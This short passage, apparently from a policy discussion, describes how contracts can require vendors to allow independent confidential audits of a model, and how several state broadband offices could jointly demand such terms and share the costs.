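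A contract can provide something similar where no such law applies. It can require the vendor to let an independent auditor examine the model in confidence and report any faults to the agency. A small state broadband office may have little power to insist on this alone, but several states could demand the same terms and share the cost of the audit.
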